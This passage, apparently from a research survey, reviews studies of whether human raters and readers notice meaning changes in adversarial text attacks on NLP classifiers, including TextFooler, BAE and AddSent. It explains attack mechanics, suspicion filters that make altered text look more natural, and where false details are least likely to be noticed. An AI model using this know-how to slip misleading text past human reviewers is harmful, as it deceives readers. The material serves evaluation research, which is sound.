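Hauser and colleagues had workers rate individual word swaps instead of whole texts. For each of four attacks, the team showed 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 in context. In context, a worker saw two fragments, one above the other, in a window of 11 words with the changed word highlighted. Ten workers rated each bare pair and five rated each pair of fragments, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree").

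Hauser and colleagues paid workers about two cents for a bare pair and ten cents for a pair of fragments. They rejected anyone who submitted a set of five fragment pairs in under a minute.

| Attack | Average, word pair only | Average, in context | Above 5, word pair only | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% | 6% |
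| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% | 2% |

No attack reached an average of 4, the neutral answer, in either version. Context had the largest effect on PWWS, whose average fell by more than a point, as one would expect from an attack that doesn't check whether a synonym has the right sense, such as "urge" for "recommend". The two attacks that choose words with BERT scored slightly higher in context, perhaps because their words fit the sentence. The two versions used different swaps, though, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

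BAE has the strictest sentence similarity threshold of the four attacks but the lowest ratings, so its high similarity scores did not prevent changes in meaning.

To get from single swaps to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues used the formula

share of valid attacks = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of swaps that people accept. The result depends heavily on q, which is uncertain. An observed 24 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 17% to 33%. For a text with two swaps, that gives anything from 3% to 11% valid, and for three swaps, from 0.5% to 3.6%.

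The cut-off matters just as much. If a swap needs an average rating of 6 ("Agree") instead of 5 ("Somewhat Agree") to pass, q for TextFooler drops from 24% to 12%, and the estimate for a text with two swaps drops from about 6% to 1.4%. Most texts with several swaps fail under any of these settings, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

### When people choose the replacement words

Perhaps the attack programs choose words badly, and a person could fool the classifier without changing the meaning. To test this, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 Mechanical Turk workers attack RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The model had been trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw how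 the classifier's prediction had changed, and colours marked the words that affected it most. They had to try at least 15 rounds of changes on each review.

When workers could swap in any words they liked, they fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning and grammar, they fooled it on 48.8% of 170 reviews. Researchers with experience in language processing fooled it even less often under the same rules. The paper doesn't explain this, but the researchers may have taken the rules more seriously.

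Mozes and colleagues then ran four attack programs on the same reviews and hired other people, through the platform Prolific, to judge the results. Each rater saw single reviews rather than pairs and rated either the sentiment or the naturalness from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per review. They counted an altered review as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original's label, and left out the 80 texts that averaged exactly 3.

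| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Sentiment kept in successful attacks | Sentiment kept in failed attacks | Loss of naturalness in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 0.50 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) | 0.67 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | −0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | no failures | 0.17 |

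(SememePSO takes its replacements from a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. The last column covers only reviews that kept their sentiment, and a negative number means that the altered reviews looked more natural than the originals.)

The people did not beat the programs on either measure of quality. Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough yield of 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. For successful attacks, the differences in naturalness between people and programs were not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference. People did use fewer queries, needing about 11 for a success that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. These counts exclude the queries that produced the coloured hints.

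The gap between 58% and 90% is more revealing, because the same workers followed the same instructions but the sentiment survived much less often in the texts that fooled the classifier. The programs' texts show the same pattern less strongly. A search that stops when the classifier changes its answer favours texts whose correct answer has changed, evidently also when a person does the searching.

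TextFooler's 93% and the 4% estimate of Hauser and colleagues measure different things. One negative review in the study by Mozes and colleagues calls a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer has ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Raters gave the altered review a naturalness score of 4.0 and still gave it a sentiment score of 1.0, the most negative possible, presumably because the rest of it was so damning. The correct label was therefore still negative, and the classifier was wrong to switch to "positive". But anyone who compared the two versions of that sentence would say that its meaning had been reversed.

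### What trained workers rejected from Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues also had workers label single altered texts and counted a text as good only if at least four of five workers gave it the original label. They used five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), finding duplicate questions (QQP), checking whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and two kinds of entailment test (MNLI and RTE).

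Around 90% of the machine-made examples were lost, most of them to automatic filters before any annotator saw them. These filters removed examples with too many changed words, as well as those that fooled one classifier but not two others. The paper's summary attributes the loss to changed meanings or confused annotators, but a text that fails to fool a second classifier may still be a good paraphrase.

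The breakdown for word-level attacks allows a better estimate. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Removed by automatic filters | Removed because fewer than four workers agreed | Removed because workers agreed on a different label | Share of texts shown to workers that they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 53% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
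| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 58% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 70% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 68% |

So the workers rejected between half and three quarters of the texts they saw. In every task, disagreement among the workers removed more texts than agreement on a new label did. Many of the texts they disagreed on had presumably become too garbled or ambiguous to label with confidence, rather than taking on a clear new meaning.

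Workers' verdicts also depended on the type of attack. On the film reviews, they rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples that reached them but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which misspells words. Similarly, human judges in CheckThat! found that look-alike characters preserved the meaning, while replacing words usually did not.

Some of the rejected texts were probably valid, because workers make mistakes and the rule requires at least four out of five to choose the correct label. On unaltered MNLI examples, workers were right 80.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rule would reject about 25% of valid texts. On film reviews, where accuracy was 89.2%, it would reject about 9%.

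Three estimates of how many of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid differ widely. About 93% keep their sentiment when raters judge a long film review as a whole. Among one-sentence reviews that passed the automatic filters, about 37% keep their label by the vote of four trained workers. Only about 4% keep their meaning if every swap has to be acceptable. The texts and the attack's settings also differ, but much of the variation must come from what the researchers asked people to judge.

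Wang and colleagues report a human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished collection, a figure that should be read with caution. They compared one random worker's label with the majority's label, which they treated as the truth. The filter kept only texts for which at least four of the five workers had chosen the majority label, so the expected accuracy is at least 80% whatever the texts are like.

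### Five votes and shared misreadings

Researchers use several raters per text because their individual mistakes should cancel out. Suppose five people judge whether an altered text keeps the meaning, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 ≈ 0.84

The vote is right 84% of the time, and with 25 raters it would be right 98% of the time.

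But the errors may come from the texts rather than the raters. Suppose one pair in five contains a change that everybody overlooks, such as a different middle initial in a long name. If each rater is right on 87.5% of the other pairs, individual accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. The vote is wrong on all the misleading pairs, so adding raters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%. If 30% of pairs mislead everyone and the rest mislead nobody, the vote is no more accurate than one rater.

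| Where the errors come from | One rater | Five raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater errs independently | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% of pairs mislead everyone, the rest cause independent errors | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% of pairs mislead everyone, the rest cause no errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Real votes are less accurate than they would be if workers made errors independently. Wang and colleagues tested their workers on 100 unaltered examples per task and compared the accuracy of individual workers with that of a vote.

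| Task | One worker | Vote | Three independent workers would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.2% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| MNLI | 80.4% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| RTE | 85.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| QNLI | 85.6% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| QQP | 86.4% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The figures in the last column are calculated, and for five workers they would be higher, between 94% and 99%. With 100 examples per task, any single shortfall could be due to chance, but all five tasks show one. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the official labels, which voting could not correct.

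Adversarial text probably makes the problem worse. When human readers screen the results of an adversarial search, the texts that pass are the ones with changes that readers tend to miss, and five readers may well miss the same change.

### Language models among the workers

All these ratings date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were in general use. A researcher who repeats the studies today can't be sure that the ratings come from people rather than chatbots.

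Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch people who click without reading. Planted pairs like "good" and "bad" or "sofa" and "couch" serve the same purpose, but a language model doesn't skip the reading and would answer them at least as easily.

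Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how often programs do this. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. They also tested respondents on seven online platforms, where the share who failed at least one was 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk and between 9% and 20% on the rest.

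The samples were small (100 respondents for Mechanical Turk), and failing a test isn't proof of automation, since a person who pastes in text from elsewhere can fail too. Zhang and colleagues also did not argue that the tests are unbeatable. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. More importantly, the tests may not catch a person who only consults a chatbot for some answers. Westwood cites a 2024 sample from Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question.

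A rating task might tempt people less to use a chatbot, because clicking "Agree" takes less effort than asking one. It also gives detectors less evidence, because someone who only picks one of five answers doesn't type anything. The most effective test by far looked at how people type, and it alone flagged 37% of the Mechanical Turk respondents.

Two workers who consult the same model don't cast independent votes. If two of the five raters with 70% accuracy pass on the answers of one model that is also right 70% of the time, the accuracy of the majority vote falls from 84% to 78%. If three do, the model decides every verdict and the accuracy is 70%. A better model would raise these numbers, but the check would then be a more expensive way of using a language model as the judge. If the attack had used the same model to filter its candidates, the supposedly human validation would repeat the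 filter's mistakes.

If every flagged respondent were a language model, a random group of five would have a model majority about a third of the time on Mechanical Turk and about 0.2% of the time on Prolific. Mechanical Turk announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's articles overstate the case and conflate distinct risks. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives this argument some support, at least for that platform.

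Dishonest humans are an older problem and may be just as harmful to judgements of meaning. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research into suspected bots that turned out to be people abroad with little or no English. It also mentions Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers for sale. Researchers who require 5,000 completed tasks and a 99% success rate learn little about a worker who has bought the account.

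### Trained and expert raters

Wang and colleagues screened workers with a test as well as by their records. For each task, 100 workers labelled 20 practice examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Those who got at least 17 right could go on to the altered texts, at twice the pay. Seventy workers passed for film reviews but only 33 for MNLI.

A worker who is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least 17 of the 20 test examples right, which meets the 85% pass mark. Luck on such a short test probably explains why the workers who qualified for MNLI averaged 80.4% on fresh examples, below the pass mark.

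The qualified workers agreed well with one another on unaltered examples, with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, between 0.60 and 0.74. On the altered texts, before any were removed for disagreement, kappa averaged between 0.11 and 0.38. QNLI had the largest drop, from 0.68 to 0.11. Since qualified workers agreed on the unaltered examples, the altered texts themselves must have caused much of the disagreement.

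Experts have the same difficulty. The annotators in CheckThat! worked on such attacks and compared both versions under written rules, but they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). None of these studies gave the same altered texts to experts and to untrained workers, so the benefit of expertise is unknown. Using raters whom the researchers know personally removes the doubt about who is answering, but someone still has to settle the pairs on which they disagree.

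## Readers who see only the altered text

Outside studies, people who read adversarial text rarely see the original. A reader of a product review or phishing email can only judge whether the wording is odd and whether the claims agree with what they know.

Whether readers can detect changed meaning from the altered text alone depends on the change. They can tell that something is wrong with the headline "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline" without seeing the original. But when a tweet about a missed flight in San Jose is changed to say Denver, it reads just as naturally, and even a careful reader can't detect the change unless they know where the passenger was. The same is true of most changed numbers.

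To test how well people spot odd wording, Morris and colleagues showed ten judges film-review sentences one at a time and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. TextFooler had altered half of them. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, report that the judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and reprint some of the votes. When "really rather special" became "really rather singular", nine of the ten judges thought a human had written the sentence, the same number as for the original. When a film's "paper thin supporting characters" became "paper lean favours qualities", seven suspected a computer. One unaltered review, which mentions a "tearjerker" and a "heavy irish brogue", split the judges five to five, and so did its altered version.

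### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran a much larger survey for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They used nine word-swap attacks on classifiers of IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and kept to texts of at most 50 words. They spread the sample evenly over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words (20% for two attacks), so the mix isn't necessarily what the attacks would produce on their own.

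Of the 378 participants, 200 came from Prolific and the rest from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. They learned at the start that a program had altered some texts by replacing words, but not that it looked for synonyms. The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Each participant saw five originals and five altered texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They labelled the sentiment, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether the text was human-written or computer-altered. If they chose "computer-altered", they marked the words they thought had changed.
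2. They saw four more altered texts, with the number of changed words given, and had to find that many.
3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors and preserved the meaning.

Participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and the wrong label to the other 28%. They also gave the wrong label to 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28% that people often quote as the share readers misread.

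These figures don't directly give the share of altered texts that are still valid. Call that share v, and suppose readers label valid altered texts as accurately as originals. If all the other texts now clearly express the opposite sentiment, readers will give them the original's label only by mistake, 11.22% of the time:

0.8878v + 0.1122(1 − v) = 0.7186, so v ≈ 0.78

If the other texts are so garbled that readers have to guess, half the guesses will match the original's label:

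0.8878v + 0.5(1 − v) = 0.7186, so v ≈ 0.56

The truth is probably somewhere between the two.

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. On an even mix of the two, they would be right about 69.5% of the time, almost the same as the judges in the smaller study. Native speakers had no advantage, detecting 54.8% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for people with limited proficiency in English and 64.6% for people with professional proficiency.

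When participants didn't know how many words had changed, they found 45.28% of the changed words in texts they had already called computer-altered. If the altered texts they missed had as many changed words, they found about 27% of the changed words overall (0.60 × 0.45). When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38%. Picking words at random would find a little under 20% in this sample, so participants did better than chance, but they still missed almost half.

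### Clear texts and suspicious texts

Participants rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 on average and that of originals at 3.44. Clarity had a large effect on suspicion:

| Clarity of the altered text | Share suspected |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

Participants suspected the clearest altered texts hardly more often than they suspected originals.

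Across the nine attacks, how clear the altered text is can differ greatly from how well it preserves the original meaning. The last column of the next table gives ratings from the third part of the survey, on a scale from 1 (the altered text does not preserve the meaning) to 4 (it does).

| Attack | Given the original's label | Suspected | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
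| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – |

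BAE and CLARE preserved meaning worst, and participants labelled their texts little better than by guessing, yet these attacks were among the least suspected. Both use language models to choose replacement words that fit the sentence, and these can be antonyms of the originals. Texts altered by Kuleshov's attack kept their label almost as often as unaltered texts did, but participants suspected nearly two thirds of the altered texts.

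Across the nine attacks, suspicion has a correlation of −0.79 with clarity, but only −0.15 with preserved meaning and 0.09 with correct labels. Nine attacks are too few for precise estimates. The correlation with clarity may also be inflated, because the same person answered both questions about a text. But that person also labelled the sentiment, and suspicion has almost no correlation with whether those labels were correct.

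Bad grammar may have made the survey's participants considerably more suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that it didn't. They may have taken "yes" to mean that a text had grammar errors. The form asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant good grammar. Participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts that got a "yes" and 73.0% of those that got a "no".

The figures for individual attacks also suggest that the grammar-error measure for readers who see only the altered text may really count texts with good grammar. CLARE has the most reported errors on this measure (53.8%) but adds the fewest when readers see both versions (16.4%). BERT-Attack has the fewest reported errors (23.7%) but adds the most (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is −0.91.

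### Suspicion on a five-point scale

Tonni and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate their suspicion on a scale, because a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish slight doubt from complete certainty. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The workers rated 603 short film reviews, each in its original form and four altered versions. Pruthi's attack misspells words, while TextFooler, BAE and Alzantot's genetic algorithm replace them. Workers saw one sentence at a time and never saw two versions of the same review.

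| Text | Average score | Scored 2 to 5 | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 61% | 17% |
| Alzantot | 2.23 | 66% | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 65% | 21% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 76% | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 75% | 35% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 71% | 27% |

If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, workers suspected 27% of the altered texts, which Tonni and colleagues call "ridiculously low". If every score above 1 counts, the rate is 71%, which they consider closer to the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found in an earlier survey. But the workers then also suspected 61% of the originals, while the survey participants suspected only 21%. The gap between altered and original texts is about 10 points with either cut-off, compared with 39 points in the survey, so these workers were evidently much worse at telling the two apart.

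There are several possible reasons. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included heavily altered texts, and they asked about grammar and clarity just before asking about suspicion, which may have made people look harder. Results for BAE also conflict. It drew less suspicion than TextFooler in the survey but much more in the other study, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why. This reversal makes BAE a weak example of an attack that changes the meaning without looking odd. CLARE may be a better one, but the second study didn't include it.

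Workers didn't agree much with one another either. Three workers scored each of 315 sentences, and their highest and lowest scores were 1.8 points apart on average. If they had picked scores at random, in the same overall proportions, the gap would have been about 2.1 points. Three colleagues, all native English speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated 75 sentences and were about 1.9 points apart, so the disagreement isn't limited to Mechanical Turk.

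In a smaller follow-up, Tonni and colleagues truthfully told workers that a computer had altered most of the sentences. The average score for altered texts rose from 2.42 to 2.64, but it rose more for originals, from 2.05 to 2.42. The warning made workers more suspicious of both and, if anything, worse at telling them apart.

Tonni and colleagues also compared the suspicion scores with automatic measures of how close each altered text was to its original. The correlation was −0.09 for BERTScore and −0.14 for BLEURT, so texts that score as faithful on these metrics are hardly less likely to look suspicious. Noise in the human scores may be part of the reason. Still, a model trained to predict those scores from the text and features such as GPT-4's suspicion rating reached a correlation of 0.52.

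An attacker can use a model that predicts how suspicious a text looks as one more filter. When Tonni and colleagues made TextFooler reject candidates with a high predicted suspicion score, people found the new version more human-looking than the usual one in 18 of 23 pairs. In one of these, the usual version contains "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators", and the new one has "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators". People judged only which sentence looked human-written, so the comparison doesn't show whether the less suspicious texts kept more of the original meaning.

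### Closeness to the original

People need the original text to judge whether its meaning has changed. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed workers both versions with the changed words marked and asked how close they were, from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). They used TextFooler to alter 603 film reviews and 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews. For the Trustpilot reviews, the classifier under attack guessed the writer's gender. The average scores were near the middle of the scale, at 2.94 for the film reviews and 2.82 for the customer reviews.

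They then looked at three types of change that they expected to strike people as odd:

| Change in a Trustpilot review | Reviews | Average closeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered name | 100 | 3.12 |
| Wrong form of a word | 598 | 2.84 |
| Word from another language | 22 | 2.78 |
| All reviews | 1,800 | 2.82 |

Only altered names had a statistically significant effect on the scores. In one review, cables imported "from the us and china" became cables imported "from the us and porcelain", which looks odd even without the original. Replacing China with Japan wouldn't look odd, but a worker who could see both versions would immediately notice the change. The study doesn't separate names that became nonsense from names that became other plausible names, although a reader who has only the altered text would notice the nonsense much more easily.

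All three types together explain less than 1% of the variation in scores, and some of the remaining variation comes from disagreement among workers. When three workers rated the same customer review, their highest and lowest scores were about 1.85 points apart on average, no closer than random scores would be. Workers agreed better than chance on the film reviews.

In the second half of the study, Tonni and colleagues took the 449 customer reviews with bad scores (4 or 5) and repeated the attack with rules against all three types of change. The new version scored better in 247 cases. But many texts with a bad first score would do better on a second rating even if nobody changed them. Replacing each score with one picked at random from the whole collection would improve about 350 of the 449. The overall average also improved, from 2.82 to 2.54, but this figure uses the new version only where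 it scored better, so it could not get worse. Banning changes to names is sensible for an attacker who wants to preserve the meaning, but these ratings are weak evidence that it worked.

### Moses on the Ark

Readers who haven't seen the original could still notice a false name in a fluent sentence if they know the facts. Psychologists have studied how often people notice such errors by asking questions like "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the biblical story is about Noah.

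Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned people that some of the questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements that began with the false name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", were true or false, and the error rate fell to 26.5%. In a third, the illusion was stronger when the false name was closer in meaning to the right one, and it disappeared when the false name was Nixon.

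A false name is also more likely to go unnoticed if it sounds like the true one, for example when both have the same number of syllables or the same first vowel. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a question about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

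Reder and Kusbit found evidence against the idea that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the other person meant to ask. They told some people to ignore small errors and others to answer literally, which meant replying "can't say" to a distorted question. If people noticed the errors anyway, answering literally should have been easier, since they wouldn't have to ignore anything. But the people answering literally made more mistakes and took longer to respond.

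Speckmann and Unkelbach included "can't say" as an answer to every question, so participants could choose it without being impolite. In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them distorted. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the proper ones, and they answered 49% of the distorted questions as though they were valid. Some students probably didn't know the right name, since a similar group knew it only 70% of the time. But even if all the correct "can't say" answers came from students who knew the name, those students still missed about 44% of the errors they could have caught (1 − 0.39/0.70). In later experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort isn't the main cause either.

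Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, likewise describe people who overlook errors even though they later show that they knew the right name. The usual explanation is that people only partly match a question against memory and accept it when enough of it fits. Ferreira and Patson (2007) describe language comprehension more generally as "good enough", meaning that people build an understanding that suits the task at hand, which is often just to give a sensible reply.

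This is a problem for human review of adversarial text, because word-swap attacks look for replacements close in meaning to the original word. A similarity threshold would reject Nixon as a replacement for Noah but might well accept Moses. When such an attack changes a name, as when TextFooler changed Singapore to Malaysia, it tends to choose the kind of false name that people overlook.

Speckmann and Unkelbach cite work by Song and Schwarz in which people fell for the illusion less often when the question was harder to process. A clumsy replacement elsewhere in the sentence might therefore make a reader more likely to question the name, but none of the attack studies tested this.

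### Reading a text twice

In change-detection experiments, people read a short text and then read it again, sometimes with one word changed. They need to remember what they have just read, but they don't need any outside knowledge. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues (2004), in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, used this method to test how emphasis affects what readers retain. A sentence can single out a word, which puts it in narrow focus. For example, "It was the doctor who called" puts narrow focus on the doctor, while the focus in "The doctor called" is broader.

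Readers noticed changes more readily when the changed word was in narrow focus. They also seemed to retain finer distinctions in its meaning, according to Sanford, Sanford and colleagues in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*. Outside narrow focus, a reader may remember roughly what kind of thing the text mentioned, so a replacement of the same kind still fits. Sturt and colleagues conclude that readers don't always take in the full meaning of a word. The drop from 52.3% to 26.5% when Moses moved to the front of the sentence is consistent with this, although the task also changed from answering a question to judging a statement.

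The effect doesn't appear in every version of the experiment. In *Change detection*, a noun such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or the unrelated "prince". Readers who saw both sentences in one language noticed nearly all the changes, whether or not the word was emphasized. Bilingual readers, who saw the first sentence in English and the second in French, noticed more changes when the word was emphasized or the new word was unrelated. They couldn't rely on remembering the exact word, so their results may be a better measure of memory for meaning.

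An attacker who wants a false detail to go unnoticed would therefore do best to put it where the sentence doesn't draw attention to it. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by their effect on the classifier, and these may not be the words a reader concentrates on.

### Awkwardness and changed meaning

Noticing awkward wording and noticing a changed meaning are different abilities, and these studies measure them separately:

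| Task | What people can compare the text with | What the task measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a computer altered a text, or marking the altered words (Dyrmishi and colleagues; the suspicion study by Tonni and colleagues) | their sense of normal writing | noticing awkwardness |
| Labelling the sentiment of a single text (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | nothing | neither, only whether the label survives |
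| Rating preserved meaning or closeness (Dyrmishi and colleagues; the closeness study by Tonni and colleagues) | the original, in full view | noticing changed meaning |
| Answering a distorted question (Erickson and Mattson; Speckmann and Unkelbach) | what they know | noticing changed meaning |
| Reading a text twice (Sturt and colleagues) | their memory of the original | noticing changed wording or meaning |

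The 60% suspicion rate therefore doesn't measure how often readers detect a changed meaning, because it includes clumsy texts that kept their meaning and leaves out fluent texts whose meaning changed. The psychological experiments come closer, but their participants either knew the right answer or had just read the original, unlike someone reading a stranger's tweet about a missed flight in Denver.

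## Why rewriting a passage costs more than swapping words

Jia and Liang added a sentence to each paragraph in their reading test instead of paraphrasing the paragraph, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. In one of their illustrations, changing two words turns "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" into a different claim, "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Because they left the original wording alone, they only had to make sure that the added sentence didn't contradict the correct answer.

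Each sentence added by the AddSent attack needed the work of eight people. The program starts with a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names with similar names, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, such as "Central Park", and applies about 50 hand-written rules to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The rules produce some bad English, so five crowd workers each edited the sentence, and three more removed versions that were ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer.

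Other versions of the attack vary in how much human work and how many queries they use. Each score in the table is an average over four systems and measures how much their answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale up to 100.

| Attack | What it adds to the paragraph | People per sentence | Queries per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | – | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | an approved sentence, picked at random | 8 | none | 43.4 |
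| AddSent | the approved sentence that does the most damage | 8 | up to 5 | 31.3 |
| AddAny | ten words of gibberish | none | up to about 5,400 | 6.7 |

AddAny needs no people because the gibberish it adds has no meaning that could contradict the answer. But it takes many queries, because it tries 20 random words and every word of the question in each of ten positions. For a question of ten different words, that is 300 queries per pass. AddAny makes up to three passes over one string of words and up to three more over five strings, for a maximum of 5,400 queries.

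Writing the added text took almost no resources in any version of the attack. The resources went into human work or queries. When Jia and Liang inspected 100 of AddSent's successes by hand, they found a possible problem with only one, which is unusually few for an attack on text. AddSent achieved this by leaving the original wording unchanged, which a paraphrase can't do.

### Generating, searching and verifying

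Producing an altered text involves generating candidates, searching among them for one that fools the system, and verifying that the meaning has not changed. Each step tends to take more work when rewriting a passage than when swapping words.

| | Swapping a word | Rewriting a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | look up the word in a list | write every sentence again |
| Searching | change one place and keep the rest | a new version can differ everywhere |
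| Verifying | compare one place with the original | match every claim in both directions |

A rewritten passage takes more checking than a swapped word. Suppose a passage makes 20 claims. A checker has to look for each claim in the rewrite to make sure nothing is missing, then look for each of the rewrite's claims in the original to make sure nothing was added. That makes 40 comparisons. If the checker wrongly reports a mismatch in 2% of comparisons, independently, it accepts a faithful rewrite with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A swapped word that affects only one claim needs two comparisons, so a faithful swap passes about 96% of the time.

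Some swaps need a check of the whole text. If an attacker changes a company's name in the first sentence, a later sentence that mentions its headquarters may no longer make sense. But the checker can at least locate the change.

### How many rewrites survive

A passage keeps its meaning only if every sentence does. If each sentence survives rewriting with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, a ten-sentence passage survives intact with probability

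0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The result depends heavily on the quality of the rewriting and the length of the passage:

| Chance that one sentence survives | 10 sentences intact | 30 sentences intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

Real errors probably cluster. If a model gets a passage's subject wrong, it may get several sentences wrong at once. For the same total number of errors, clustering leaves more passages without errors.

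The amount of rewriting also depends on how the attacker handles failures. If one bad sentence means redoing the whole passage, a 30-sentence passage takes an average of 4.7 attempts at a survival rate of 0.95, or about 140 rewritten sentences. If the attacker redoes only the bad sentences, the total falls to about 32, but this requires a checker that can identify them. Redoing sentences individually also misses errors that arise between sentences. "The nurse called the doctor" is a fair rewrite of "The doctor got a call from the nurse", but if the next sentence begins with "She", a reader may now take it to refer to someone else.

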